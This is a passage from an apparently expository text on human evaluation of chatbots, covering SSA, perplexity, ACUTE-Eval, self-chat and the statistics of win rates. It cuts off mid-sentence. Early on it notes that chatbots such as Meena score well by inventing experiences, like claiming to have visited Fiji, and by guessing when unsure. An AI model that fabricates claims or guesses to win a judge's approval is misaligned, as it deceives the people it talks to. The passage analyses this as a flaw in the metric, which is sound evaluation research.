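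It isn't always clear what "specific" means either. When told "You know nothing, Jon Snow!", a line from *Game of Thrones*, Cleverbot answered that it was not Jon Snow. That reply would fit very few other conversations, but its published label is "not specific". Bae and colleagues suggest that judges disagree when a reply is closely tied to the conversation but plain in itself, or the other way round.

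Chatbots can also earn full marks by making things up. When someone mentioned Fiji, Meena replied that it had been there once and had never been anywhere more beautiful. The published labels for this reply are sensible and specific, although the program has never been anywhere. The reply would be fine from a human, and the test is meant to measure how human-like a chatbot is. Judges can reject an invented life story if it contradicts itself or common knowledge, as when Meena told another person that it lived in southern Arizona, where there was plenty of surfing. If the story is consistent and plausible, nothing in the instructions counts against it.

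False statements should fail the first question, but judges have to notice them. Adiwardana and colleagues ask judges to use common sense and don't describe any step in which they look things up. In one of the published chats, Meena recommended *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges* to someone who had seen neither. Asked for the main characters, it named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck, who are in neither film. The person happened to ask a follow-up question, which exposed the mistake. A more trusting partner could easily have labelled the answer sensible and specific.

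This makes q in the calculation above the chance that the judge will accept a reply, which can be much higher than the chance that the reply is true. An honest "I'm not sure" will usually earn ½, so guessing raises a chatbot's expected SSA whenever the guess has a better than even chance of being believed. For Meena's successor, LaMDA, Google added further labels, including one for whether known sources support a claim.

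### How well SSA tracks human-likeness

Adiwardana and colleagues present SSA as a proxy for how human-like a chatbot is. To check this, they repeated the static evaluation but asked crowdworkers whether each reply looked like one a human might give. Across several chatbots and humans, the two sets of results had an R² of 0.96, meaning that a straight-line relationship with one measure accounts for 96% of the variation in the other.

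That is a close fit, but it is weak evidence about individual replies, because each system contributes only one point to the comparison. The systems also range from chatbots that often talk nonsense to real people, and many reasonable measures of quality would correlate across a range that wide.

Sensibleness alone tracked human-likeness more closely (R² = 0.99) than specificity alone did (R² = 0.89). Adding the specificity question therefore made SSA a slightly worse match for human-likeness than sensibleness by itself. This makes sense, since people do say "I don't know", and a single such reply looks perfectly human. The better argument for the specificity question is that without it a chatbot can score well by being dull, as GenericBot showed. SSA thus combines a measure of human-likeness with a preference for lively conversation, and that preference has to be defended separately.

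The group still prefer SSA to asking about human-likeness directly. They argue that it is more objective, is easier for crowdworkers to understand, and penalises boring replies. When Roller and colleagues evaluated BlenderBot, they instead asked judges which of two speakers sounded more human, arguing that this was better than using a proxy.

### Perplexity as a substitute for judges

SSA needs thousands of human labels for each new model, so a reliable automatic substitute would save a lot of work. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training, then compared each version's perplexity with its SSA. Versions with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted human messages better, had higher SSA, with an R² of 0.93 in live chat and 0.94 on the fixed contexts. This surprised the researchers because BLEU and similar scores had done so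 badly. They suggested that a human-level SSA of 86% might be within reach with lower perplexity, though they weren't sure the trend would continue.

All these versions had learned from the same conversations and chose their replies in the same way, so the correlation shows that a network that predicts better also converses better when everything else stays fixed. It doesn't show that perplexity can replace judges when a developer changes how the program picks its replies.

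The method used to choose a reply greatly affects its quality. Adiwardana and colleagues asked the version of Meena with the best perplexity why it liked the ocean, and used beam search to find its most probable replies. The top ones included "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." They then used sample-and-rank, which generates several replies partly at random and keeps the most probable. These candidates mentioned snorkelling, the smell of the sea and growing up in a desert. All of them were much less probable under the model than the beam-search replies, but they were clearly better conversation.

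In sample-and-rank, a setting called temperature controls the randomness. If the network gives each possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, the program picks that token with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. A low temperature favours common words, which are safe but vague. A high one gives rarer words such as names a better chance, but also lets in more mistakes. Temperature thus controls much the same trade-off between risk and detail as the calculation about SSA.

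The base version of Meena generated 20 candidate replies at a temperature of 0.88. Choosing the best of the 20 instead of using a single random reply raised SSA by about ten points in static evaluation. Generating 400 candidates made the replies less sensible and hardly more specific than 20 did.

Two further changes took Meena from 72% to 79% in live chat. The first raised the temperature to 1 but limited each choice to the 40 most likely tokens, which brought the score to 74%. That gain is small, given that each score is uncertain by about a point.

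The second change dealt with repetition. The basic Meena began to repeat itself towards the end of about a third of its live conversations. It kept telling one person that it would love to go to Japan, even when the person asked whether it was lying. The group added a rule that rejected any candidate reply that shared a long sequence of words with an earlier turn, and SSA rose from 74% to 79%. The improved version also filtered offensive replies, but the group don't report the filter's effect on the score separately.

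Neither of the two changes altered the network, so its perplexity stayed the same while SSA rose by seven points, half the gap between the basic version and humans. Lowering perplexity was therefore only one way to improve the score, and a simple rule against repetition raised it considerably by itself.

BlenderBot provides a more direct counterexample. The version with 9.4 billion parameters had a better (lower) perplexity on Reddit conversations than the one with 2.7 billion, 12.2 compared with 13.3. But when Roller and colleagues had judges compare the two directly, the judges chose the smaller model as more engaging 56% of the time. The researchers give no significance test for this result, and if there were about 140 judgments, as in their self-chat tests, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten. The smaller model also did better against Meena.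 Judges found it more engaging than Meena in 75% of comparisons, compared with 67% for the larger model.

SSA is meant to track human-likeness, however, and the two models did about equally well on that. Judges said the smaller one sounded more human than Meena 65% of the time, and the larger one 66% of the time. BlenderBot's results therefore don't contradict the relationship between perplexity and SSA that Adiwardana and colleagues found within one family of models, but they do show that a developer can't rely on perplexity to find the chatbot people would most like to talk to.

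Changing only the length of the replies, which doesn't affect perplexity, had an even larger effect. With ordinary beam search, the smaller BlenderBot tied with Meena on engagingness and won 46% of comparisons on humanness. When Roller and colleagues made the same network write at least 20 tokens per reply, it won 75% of comparisons on engagingness and 65% on humanness.

### Were the comparisons fair?

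XiaoIce's score of 31% is the result most open to dispute. It is lower than GenericBot's 35%, although GenericBot was scored on fixed contexts and XiaoIce on live chat. Because XiaoIce is a popular product, either the chats or the measure might seem unfair to it.

The labelling seems sound. Mandarin-speaking crowdworkers labelled 1,173 of XiaoIce's replies, and their agreement (an alpha of 0.54 for sensibleness and 0.40 for specificity) was higher than for Meena. Four Mandarin-speaking volunteers who hadn't seen those labels relabelled 25 of the conversations and got an SSA of 36%, slightly higher than the crowdworkers' figure but still far below the other chatbots' scores.

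The conditions of the chats are harder to defend, and relabelling the conversations can't correct for them. Most of the volunteers who talked to XiaoIce shared one account on the social network Weibo, and the researchers had no obvious way to clear XiaoIce's memory between conversations. XiaoIce's developers told them that both problems would hurt its performance, because it builds up a profile of each user. The developers also said that Weibo had recently been running a limited version, which they expected to give less satisfactory replies.

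XiaoIce was designed to keep people coming back over a long period, with more emphasis on qualities such as empathy. The volunteers reported that it showed empathy and personality, though its replies often didn't make sense or had little to do with the conversation. SSA doesn't measure empathy or whether people come back. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge both limits and concede that the comparison arguably favours Meena. The low score is reasonable evidence that XiaoIce often failed to make sense under these conditions, but poor evidence of how well it served its intended purpose.

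The comparison with humans also has problems. Volunteers from the company produced the human conversations, and they knew they were talking to another person. People who know they are talking to a chatbot sometimes say strange things to test it, so the chatbots may have had more difficult partners.

The labels also came from different people. In Meena's live chats, the person chatting labelled the replies. For humans, Mitsuku and XiaoIce, five crowdworkers read each reply afterwards and the majority decided its label. Majority voting tends to push acceptance rates further from 50%. If each judge independently has a 75% chance of accepting a reply, a majority of five will accept it about 90% of the time. If the chance is 25%, the majority will accept it only about 10% of the time. The effect on the published scores is hard to estimate, because judges disagree more about some replies than others.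 Majority voting would tend to raise high scores, such as the humans' for sensibleness, and lower low ones, such as XiaoIce's for specificity.

In the 2020 preprint of their BlenderBot paper, Roller and colleagues also objected that employees had conducted Meena's conversations and had known which chatbot they were talking to, since the logs contain phrases such as "Hi Meena!". People who know they are testing their own company's program might go easier on it. But Adiwardana and colleagues say that crowdworkers did the chatting in their interactive evaluation.

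The two accounts may refer to different conversations. Adiwardana and colleagues explain in an appendix that company volunteers produced the published chats, which are the logs Roller and colleagues could read. Crowdworkers could still have held the conversations behind the SSA scores. The appendix doesn't entirely settle this, because it quotes the improved Meena's 79% alongside samples of the volunteers' chats. The objection certainly applies to the published logs, which Roller and colleagues used to compare BlenderBot with Meena. Google had also removed some potentially sensitive conversations from those logs before releasing them.

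They also complain that Google hadn't released Meena, the fixed contexts or the exact wording of the two questions, so other researchers could apply the idea of SSA but couldn't repeat the measurement. The wording matters because small differences in it could easily change how often judges accept a short answer as specific.

Later users of SSA changed the procedure. Ben Elhaj Mabrouk, Ben Haj Hmida and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilingual African Embedding for FAQ Chatbots*, applied it to a program that answered questions about Covid-19 in several languages of Tunisia and Nigeria. Three judges read 100 conversations and labelled 68% of the replies sensible and 60% specific. The resulting SSA of 64% can't be meaningfully compared with Mitsuku's 56%, because one program answered health questions and the other made small talk. The labels also don't measure accuracy, which matters most in a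 health service. If someone asks how to avoid infection, "Be safe" fails because it is vague, but a detailed, wrong answer could pass if the judges didn't know it was wrong.

Bae and colleagues were more careful with the Korean phone chatbot. They warned that its fixed role and the translated questions made an exact comparison with Google's scores difficult, so they measured human performance again. Workers played the chatbot's part in 100 phone calls, and independent judges labelled the transcripts. The workers scored 95% for sensibleness and 83% for specificity, an SSA of 89%. The chatbot scored 94% and 78%, an SSA of 86%. Its SSA equals that of the humans in Google's study but is about three points below that of the workers.

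## Comparing two whole dialogues and picking a speaker

Direct comparisons of two chatbots usually showed a judge one context with a reply from each. This is quick, and a harsh judge is equally harsh on both, but it hides repetition across turns. The context also usually comes from a conversation between humans, so the chatbot never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes, as Roller and Boureau's group point out. ACUTE-Eval, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the direct comparison but shows the judge two whole dialogues.

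### How the comparison works

Researchers first collect conversations between people and each chatbot, typically about 100 per chatbot, or take them from an earlier study. A crowdworker who took no part in these conversations then reads two of them side by side, one from each chatbot. The chatbots' messages appear in two different colours and the human partners' messages in grey, because the judge should assess only the chatbots.

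The judge reads the two dialogues and answers one question below them, which has two possible answers. For engagingness, the question is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and the judge picks Speaker 1 or Speaker 2. The judge can't declare a tie. The instructions strongly encourage the judge to write a short reason.

Li and colleagues take several precautions against careless or unusual judges. If a study compares N pairs of chatbots, each worker can make at most N judgments. In early trials, limiting each worker's influence made the results highly consistent from one run to the next. The researchers also drop workers who never give a reason for their choices. Each worker's first comparison is a test that pairs a conversation between two humans with one between a human and a weak chatbot, and the researchers discard all the answers of anyone who doesn't prefer the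 human to the chatbot. Such a test is harder to build into a numerical scale, because nobody knows the correct score for a conversation.

Only one judge compares each pair of conversations. If there are enough, each conversation appears only once. Li and colleagues found that more varied pairs made the results more repeatable.

Researchers can save money by reusing conversations in new pairs. Smith and colleagues note that N conversations from each of two chatbots make N² possible pairs, so ten from each are enough for 100 comparisons. But those ten may not be typical, and a single disastrous conversation will appear in ten of the 100 comparisons. A statistical test that treats the 100 judgments as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

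### Choosing the question

Small changes to a survey question can change the answers, so Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings. They gave each wording to about 20 judges and measured agreement as the share who picked the more popular answer, which is always at least 50%. For each quality, they planned to use the wording with the highest agreement. The table paraphrases the three longest questions, which appear without quotation marks.

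| Quality | Wording | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" | 87.5% |
| | "Which speaker do you think is more captivating?" | 84.2% |
| | "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" | 82.5% |
| Interestingness | If one speaker is interesting and the other boring, which is more interesting? | 86.7% |
| | "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" | 81.5% |
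| | "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" | 70.8% |
| | "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |
| Humanness | "Which speaker sounds more human?" | 76.9% |
| | "Which speaker sounds more like a real person?" | 76.9% |
| | If one speaker is a human and the other a bot, which is the human? | 71.4% |
| Knowledge | If one speaker is knowledgeable and the other ignorant, which is more knowledgeable? | 100% |
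| | "Which speaker is more knowledgeable?" | 88.9% |
| | "Which speaker is more well-informed?" | 85.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that phrasing matters, citing the gap between 86.7% and 69.6% for interestingness. But with 20 judges, each one accounts for five percentage points, so the three engagingness questions are about one judge apart. The interestingness gap is about three judges (roughly 17 out of 20 versus 14 out of 20), and two equally good questions would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

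The judges also saw only two pairs of conversations. Li and colleagues picked one pair by hand and used it for all the questions about engagingness, interestingness and humanness, and they used the other for the questions about knowledge. Each pair compared a human with a weak chatbot that repeated itself a lot, because the researchers wanted an obvious difference that judges ought to agree on. This makes it easy to spot a confusing question, but it doesn't show which wording works best when two decent chatbots are close in quality.

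High agreement suggests that judges understood a question in the same way, but it doesn't show that the question measures the intended quality. If the researchers had asked which speaker repeated itself less, nearly everyone would have chosen the human. That question might have had the highest agreement of all, but it would measure engagingness poorly. Li and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't guarantee that judges read a question as intended, and that researchers still have to word their questions carefully. Agreement on an easy pair is weak evidence even of a shared reading, since judges who had different qualities in mind could all have chosen the human.

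One comparison gives better evidence that judges distinguished between the questions. When they compared Lost in Conversation, the ConvAI2 winner, with a chatbot modified to repeat itself less, 68% preferred Lost in Conversation for a long conversation, but only 53% thought it sounded more human and 52% found it more interesting. If judges had ignored the wording and picked the better chatbot each time, these figures should have been closer.

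The engagingness question is still broad. A judge might choose a speaker for being funny or kind, or for liking the same music. The judge must also predict what a long conversation would be like after reading a short one. Later researchers nevertheless used the question widely. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) uses the same wording, and the evaluation code that Smith and colleagues released has ready-made settings for engagingness, humanness and interestingness.

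### Testing whether a win is luck

To decide whether one chatbot has really won, Li and colleagues use a binomial test, which makes the same comparison with coin tosses as the earlier examples of win rates. If judges prefer the winner in w of n comparisons, the probability that luck alone would give a result at least that lopsided in either direction is

p = 2 × [C(n, w) + C(n, w+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

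where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of n. As before, a result counts as significant if p is below 0.05.

Roller and colleagues ran many of these tests while developing BlenderBot, with about 140 judgments in each. In one, a version with 2.7 billion parameters beat a version with 90 million by 57% to 43%, or about 80 wins out of 140. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.11), since two equally good chatbots would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

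In another test, the larger model had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, and it beat the same model without that rule by 83% to 17%. That is about 116 wins out of 140, which is too lopsided to plausibly be due to chance (p is about 10⁻¹⁵).

With 140 judgments, a chatbot needs 83 wins, or 59%, to reach significance. A win rate of 57% falls short, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the true preference could be anywhere between about 49% and 65%. If the true figure were 57%, researchers would need about 400 judgments to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The difference between the two models here was probably real, since the larger later won 75% of its comparisons with Meena and the smaller won 61%.

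Sampling error matters most when researchers hope for a tie. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* aims for models that are safer than BlenderBot and equally engaging. If 140 judges split 50–50 between two such models, the true preference could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%. Researchers therefore need more judgments to show that a safer model is just as engaging than they need to show a large improvement.

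### Seven chatbots and a human

Li and colleagues used their method to compare seven chatbots on the PersonaChat task. Three of them, Lost in Conversation, Hugging Face and the organisers' baseline, came from ConvAI2. Another three were versions of the chatbot discussed earlier, whose developers had adjusted its repetition, question-asking and use of rare words. The last was the Polyencoder, a retrieval model, which picks each reply from a stored collection instead of composing one. With humans included, there were eight speakers and 28 pairings.

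The table lists the chatbots in Li and colleagues' order of engagingness, with humans ranked above all of them. The last column gives results from self-chat, in which each chatbot talks to itself.

| Chatbot | How it replies | Wins against the next chatbot down | Wins against humans | Wins against humans, using self-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyencoder | Picks a stored reply | 53% | 47% | 39% |
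| Lost in Conversation | Writes a new one | 52% | 35% | 40% |
| Version with rarer words | Writes a new one | 55% | 48% | 37% |
| Hugging Face | Writes a new one | 51% | 36% | 19% |
| Version with more questions | Writes a new one | 57% | 29% | 28% |
| ConvAI2 baseline | Picks a stored reply | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| Version with less repetition | Writes a new one | – | 33% | 26% |

Li and colleagues describe the order as clean because every speaker beat or tied with all those below it. Pairwise comparisons don't guarantee such an order, since judges could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

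But most neighbours in the table are very close, so their exact order is uncertain. Differences between chatbots further apart are more convincing. For example, the Polyencoder won 69% of its comparisons with the version with less repetition. Even so, if all eight speakers were equally good, one or two of the 28 pairings would probably still look significant by luck.

The win rates also don't give consistent distances between chatbots. Lost in Conversation ranks above the version with rarer words but won only 35% of its comparisons with humans, compared with 48% for that version. Some of that difference may be chance. Different pairings may also bring out different strengths and weaknesses, so a chatbot's margin over one opponent may not predict its margin over another.

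The Polyencoder's win surprised the researchers because nearly all of the 23 entrants in ConvAI2 had built models that write their own replies. Its lead over the best of these was small. By 2020, Roller and Boureau's group reported that more training data and better ways of choosing words, such as setting a minimum reply length, had removed the advantage of retrieval models like the Polyencoder.

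Direct comparison also corrects a misleading impression from the ratings. Judges who read conversations from both the version with less repetition and the ConvAI2 baseline split 50–50, even though separate ratings had made the first look clearly better. It had scored 2.82 for engagingness in its own study, while the baseline scored 2.44 in the contest, according to Dinan and colleagues. Both studies used the same task, the same question and a four-point scale.

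The comparisons also cast doubt on the near-tie in engagingness between humans (3.04) and the version with more questions (2.99), since judges who compared the two directly preferred the humans by 71% to 29%. The version with rarer words had scored slightly lower, at 2.96, yet it nearly matched humans in direct comparison. When judges compared the two versions with each other, they chose the one with rarer words 59% of the time, reversing the order of the engagingness scores.

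### Chatbots talking to themselves

With self-chat, researchers don't have to collect conversations with people, which is slow and expensive. Judges then compare the self-chat conversations in the usual way, with one side of each shown in grey.

Li and colleagues repeated all 28 PersonaChat comparisons with self-chat, using conversations between two humans to represent people. Six of the seven chatbots kept the same relative order, but Hugging Face dropped from fourth place to last and lost to every other speaker.

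Its results against the ConvAI2 baseline show how misleading self-chat can be:

- In ConvAI2, people who chatted with the two systems gave Hugging Face 2.68 and the baseline 2.44.
- When judges read conversations that each system had held with people, they preferred Hugging Face by 55% to 45%.
- When judges read self-chats, they preferred the baseline by 74% to 26%.

The Hugging Face chatbot's conversations with itself quickly degenerated and looked unnatural. The judges were probably right that these conversations were bad, but that is weak evidence of what it's like for a person to talk to the chatbot. More judgments would only have made researchers more confident in a result that doesn't apply to chats with people.

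Another worry is that a powerful model could score well by copying conversations from its training data, since it writes both sides of the dialogue. Li and colleagues looked for pairs of consecutive messages that came directly from the training data. Less than 1% of the Polyencoder's pairs were copied. The highest share was about 10%, for the version that asked more questions, because it opened nearly every conversation with the same greeting and response.

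Li and colleagues recommend self-chat for early experiments, provided the results are interpreted with care. For BlenderBot, Roller and colleagues used self-chat to compare many settings, then tested the most promising models in conversations with people. Testing with people guards against choosing a chatbot that only talks well to itself, but it doesn't help if self-chat has already eliminated a chatbot like Hugging Face that would have done better with people.

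### Engaging or knowledgeable?

Li and colleagues also tested chatbots on Wizard of Wikipedia, a task in which one speaker plays an expert and the other a curious learner. The two discuss one of 1,247 topics, and the expert can look things up on Wikipedia. The researchers compared four chatbots in the role of expert. Two wrote their own replies and two picked stored ones, and one of each kind had access to Wikipedia. Judges chose which speaker was more engaging and which was more knowledgeable.

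| Comparison | More engaging | More knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Writes replies, with Wikipedia, beats writes replies without it | 67% | 79% |
| Picks replies, with Wikipedia, beats writes replies with it | 63% | 70% |
| Picks replies, without Wikipedia, beats writes replies with it | 64% | 54% |
| Picks replies, with Wikipedia, beats picks replies without it | 52% | 49% |
| Human beats picks replies with Wikipedia | 62% | 47% |
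| Human beats picks replies without Wikipedia | 48% | 48% |

Access to Wikipedia clearly helped the chatbots that wrote their own replies, and it helped more when judges were asked about knowledge, as one would expect if they were paying attention to the question.

The result for the retrieval models is less clear. Against the best chatbot that wrote its own replies, the retrieval model with Wikipedia won on knowledge by a much larger margin than the one without it. But when judges compared the two retrieval models directly, they picked each as the more knowledgeable about equally often. They also found humans no more knowledgeable than either model. A stored reply that a person wrote can sound well informed without Wikipedia, and Li and colleagues don't describe judges checking any facts. The question may therefore measure how knowledgeable a speaker sounds.

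The engagingness results contain a cycle, unlike those for PersonaChat. Judges preferred humans to the retrieval model with Wikipedia, that model to the version without Wikipedia, and that version to humans. The last two preferences were only 52% to 48%, so the cycle is probably due to chance, but it shows that pairwise results don't always produce a ranking.

### Is direct comparison more sensitive than rating?

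Li and colleagues argue that ACUTE-Eval can be more sensitive than a Likert rating, meaning it more often finds a significant difference between the same two systems. As evidence, they count significant results for the pairs of speakers where an earlier study had published ratings for both.

| Task and question | Pairings with known ratings | Significant with ratings | Significant with ACUTE-Eval, chats with people | Significant with ACUTE-Eval, self-chat |
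|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat, engagingness | 9 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| PersonaChat, interestingness | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| PersonaChat, humanness | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engagingness | 10 | 6 | 8 | – |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 17 | – |

On chats with people, ACUTE-Eval found 17 significant differences and ratings found 15. The advantage is small, and ratings did better for engagingness on PersonaChat. ACUTE-Eval's extra results for interestingness and humanness both came from comparing the same two chatbots, the version with less repetition and the one with rarer words.

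All nine self-chat results were significant, which looks much more impressive, but a significant result can still be misleading, as Hugging Face's loss to the ConvAI2 baseline shows. That pairing may well be one of the nine, since both systems had published ratings. If so, the nine successes include a result that contradicts those ratings.

ACUTE-Eval seems to have missed a difference found in the original Wizard of Wikipedia ratings. In those ratings, humans scored 1.2 points higher for engagingness than the retrieval model without Wikipedia, twice the largest gap between any two of the chatbots. ACUTE-Eval judges preferred that model to the humans by 52% to 48%. The original raters had talked to the speaker they rated, while the ACUTE-Eval judges only read the conversations. That might explain the disagreement, but there's no independent check on which group was right.

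Li and colleagues also estimated how many hours of paid work each method needs to reach significance. They again compared the version with less repetition to the one with rarer words, this time on engagingness. ACUTE-Eval separated the two but ratings did not, and self-chat took the fewest hours. Direct comparison can therefore be more efficient, but one pair of chatbots isn't enough to establish that it usually is. Smith and colleagues later found that the most sensitive method depended on which chatbots they compared.

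ACUTE-Eval has two stages, since people have to hold the conversations before others can judge them. Roller and Boureau's group acknowledge that this can make it more expensive than rating for comparing many new systems. It becomes cheaper when researchers can reuse conversations from earlier studies.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate shows which chatbot people prefer, but not how good either one is. A chatbot that mostly talks nonsense can win 75% of its comparisons if its opponent is even worse. A near-tie with humans also doesn't mean that a chatbot converses as well as a person. BlenderBot won 49% of its comparisons with humans on engagingness, yet Roller and colleagues wrote that they were nowhere near as close to solving open-domain conversation as this suggested. The conversations were short and judges saw them separately, so the judges didn't have time to get bored with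 phrases that BlenderBot overused.

A win rate also doesn't show how strongly people prefer the winner. If every judge finds chatbot A slightly better than chatbot B, A wins 100% of the time. If 60% of judges love A and the other 40% can't stand it, A wins 60% of the time. A developer might worry more about the second case, but the win rate wouldn't show that some judges strongly disliked A. Numerical ratings can record that dislike, though they are less reliable in other ways.

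The number also doesn't show why a chatbot won, which is one reason to ask judges for written explanations. Smith and colleagues analysed the words in these explanations, using comparisons in which the person chatting chose between two replies at every turn. When the two models differed only in the length of their replies, people who chose the longer reply often used words such as "information" and "detailed". Those who chose the shorter one used words such as "simple", "short" and "direct". The longer replies won overall, but a minority of people evidently preferred shorter ones.

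Another comparison was between a model trained only on Reddit and one given extra training on conversations. People who preferred the model with extra training often mentioned how well its replies followed from what they had said. Those who preferred the Reddit model tended to mention particular subjects, such as Paris or a bubble bath. Smith and colleagues suggest that these people chose less natural replies because they liked the specific references.

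Written reasons don't always explain a choice. When Smith and colleagues compared a large model with a small one, they found no clear difference between the reasons people gave for choosing each. People may also not know what influenced them. Someone who tends to prefer longer messages could sincerely write that a reply gave more information, even if most of the extra words added nothing.

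## Choosing a method: which one detects which difference

Different methods can give conflicting results for the same two chatbots. Smith and colleagues applied five methods to four closely related chatbots to find out when each method works best, and no single method was best in every case.

They started from the BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, which writes at least 20 tokens per reply, and compared it with three rivals that each differed from it in one planned way:

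- Length: the same network with no minimum reply length.
- Size: a version with 90 million parameters and the same training data.
- Fine-tuning: an equally large network that learned only from Reddit, without BlenderBot's further training (fine-tuning) on smaller sets of conversations.

Crowdworkers chatted for six turns each while playing a character described in two sentences. Some compared two candidate replies at every turn. Others talked to a single chatbot, labelled each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, then rated the chatbot on Likert scales from 1 to 5. A third group used ACUTE-Eval to compare whole dialogues, either live chats or self-chats. All the methods asked about preference, humanness and interestingness.

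Comparing one pair of chatbots on one question took an average of 5.7 hours of paid work with per-turn choices and 6.0 hours with ACUTE-Eval. Rating one chatbot took 4.4 hours for both the labels and the Likert ratings on all three questions. At those rates, comparing three pairs on three questions takes more than 50 hours with either pairwise method, while rating all four chatbots takes about 18.

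### Length, size and fine-tuning

The table shows how often the original BlenderBot won on the preference question.

| Planned difference | Pairwise per-turn | ACUTE-Eval, live chats | ACUTE-Eval, self-chat | Labels on each reply | Likert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Size | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

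These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The per-turn figure is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more turns than its rival, excluding the first turn. This exaggerates a preference, because a chatbot that wins 67% of independent choices will win a majority of five choices about 80% of the time. Of the individual choices, BlenderBot won 67% for length, 52% for size and 82% for fine-tuning.

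The Likert figure comes from a simulation, not from raters comparing the chatbots directly. Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings at random from each chatbot's results and counted how often BlenderBot's were higher.

The researchers also expected BlenderBot to be better and took a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. That is reasonable for the fine-tuning comparison, but for the length comparison it means assuming that longer replies are better. They left out the early turns after seeing that this raised BlenderBot's results, which makes the methods that judge each reply look better than they should.

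Even so, both pairwise methods easily detected the difference in length, while the average Likert ratings were close, at 4.19 and 4.02. Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice length more when they see two chatbots' messages side by side than when they talk to only one.

Per-turn choices were best at detecting the effect of fine-tuning. The Reddit chatbot's replies often made little sense in context, and the researchers think this is obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation but easier to miss when reading it afterwards. The humanness results support this explanation. BlenderBot won 93% of conversations with per-turn choices, but readers of whole live chats chose it only 54% of the time. Likert raters, who also took part in the chats but with one chatbot at a time, gave BlenderBot an effective win rate of 73%.

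Per-turn comparison, however, can make a chatbot seem better than it is. The reply the worker picks becomes part of the conversation for both chatbots, so neither has to continue from its own worst replies. For example, a chatbot that would ruin a conversation by repeating itself may do well because the other chatbot keeps introducing new material.

The difference between the larger and smaller models was hard to detect with any method. Their Likert ratings differed by 0.22 points, which could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the gap is about 0.17 with about 68 ratings per chatbot and a typical spread of about one point. The gap in humanness (4.49 against 3.94) is more convincing. In the per-turn evaluation, workers chose the larger model's first reply only 26% of the time, apparently because the larger model opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than the smaller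 one.

Smith and colleagues also tried mixing methods, with five ACUTE-Eval judgments of self-chats for every per-turn choice. BlenderBot's win rates on preference were 80% in the length comparison, 54% in the size comparison and 69% in the fine-tuning comparison. In each comparison, the mixture did better than the worst single method but not as well as the best. The researchers say they would need many more pairs of models to establish general rules for choosing a method.

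### Late turns and different days

A Likert rating at the end of a chat may not weigh all the turns equally. To check this, Smith and colleagues fitted the equation

final rating = c + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆,

where xₜ is the worker's label for the chatbot's reply at turn t and bₜ is the weight of that turn. The weights were generally larger for later turns. The researchers suggest a recency effect, meaning that people remember the latest replies best. Another possibility is that late replies reveal more about the chatbot, since greetings are easy and repetition takes time to appear. In either case, stopping a chat a few turns earlier could change its rating.

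Labels and Likert ratings also varied a lot from day to day, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so Smith and colleagues collected ratings for all four chatbots at the same time.

To compare the methods' stability, the researchers divided each method's results into blocks of 45 minutes of work. The typical variation in win rate between blocks was 6 to 9 percentage points for ACUTE-Eval with self-chat, 8 to 11 for individual per-turn choices and 14 to 16 for Likert ratings. Likert ratings vary more partly because each conversation yields only one rating per question, so a block contains few of them. Counting the winner of each conversation instead of individual choices made the per-turn win rates look more impressive, but it also raised their variation for the size comparison from 8 points to 24.

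### When ratings beat comparisons

Li and colleagues argued that ACUTE-Eval could detect differences that ratings missed. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Sarah Finch, James Finch and Jinho Choi found nearly the opposite. They had 46 students hold 400 conversations, averaging 30 turns, with four chatbots of different designs. Paid annotators who hadn't taken part then judged the conversations in four ways. They rated whole dialogues from 1 to 5, rated individual replies on the same scale, compared dialogues in pairs, and labelled each reply for concrete behaviours such as ignoring the partner.

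The ratings and comparisons covered the same eight qualities, including engagingness, consistency, relevance and overall quality. Annotators trained on three example conversations to use the 16 behaviour labels, and the researchers excluded anyone who made too many mistakes on the last one.

Four chatbots make six pairs, so each quality or label could show up to six significant differences. The researchers used 32 dialogues per chatbot for ratings and labels, and 32 pairs of dialogues for each comparison. The table counts the significant differences they found at the 5% threshold.

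| Method | Significant differences | Median time per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Rating whole dialogues | 18 of 48 | 2.8 minutes |
| Rating each reply | 26 of 48 | 19.9 minutes |
| Comparing two dialogues | 6 of 48 | 4.4 minutes |
| Labelling behaviours | 53 of 96 | 15.2 minutes (for a shortened final set of labels) |

Six significant differences in 48 comparisons is a poor result, since two or three would be expected by chance even if all the chatbots were equally good. But on overall quality, whole-dialogue ratings and comparisons each found one significant difference. Ratings did better on more specific questions, such as how well a chatbot understood emotions.

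Behaviour labels did best when they named a specific fault. The label for contradicting oneself separated five of the six pairs, while whole-dialogue ratings of consistency separated two and comparisons separated one. The label for ignoring the partner separated only two pairs, the same number as ratings of relevance.

However, a label can be excellent at telling chatbots apart even if what it measures hardly affects whether people enjoy the chat. The label for false factual statements separated all six pairs, but labels about knowledge predicted the students' own quality ratings poorly. The labels for ignoring the partner and for self-contradiction predicted those ratings much better.

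Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree:

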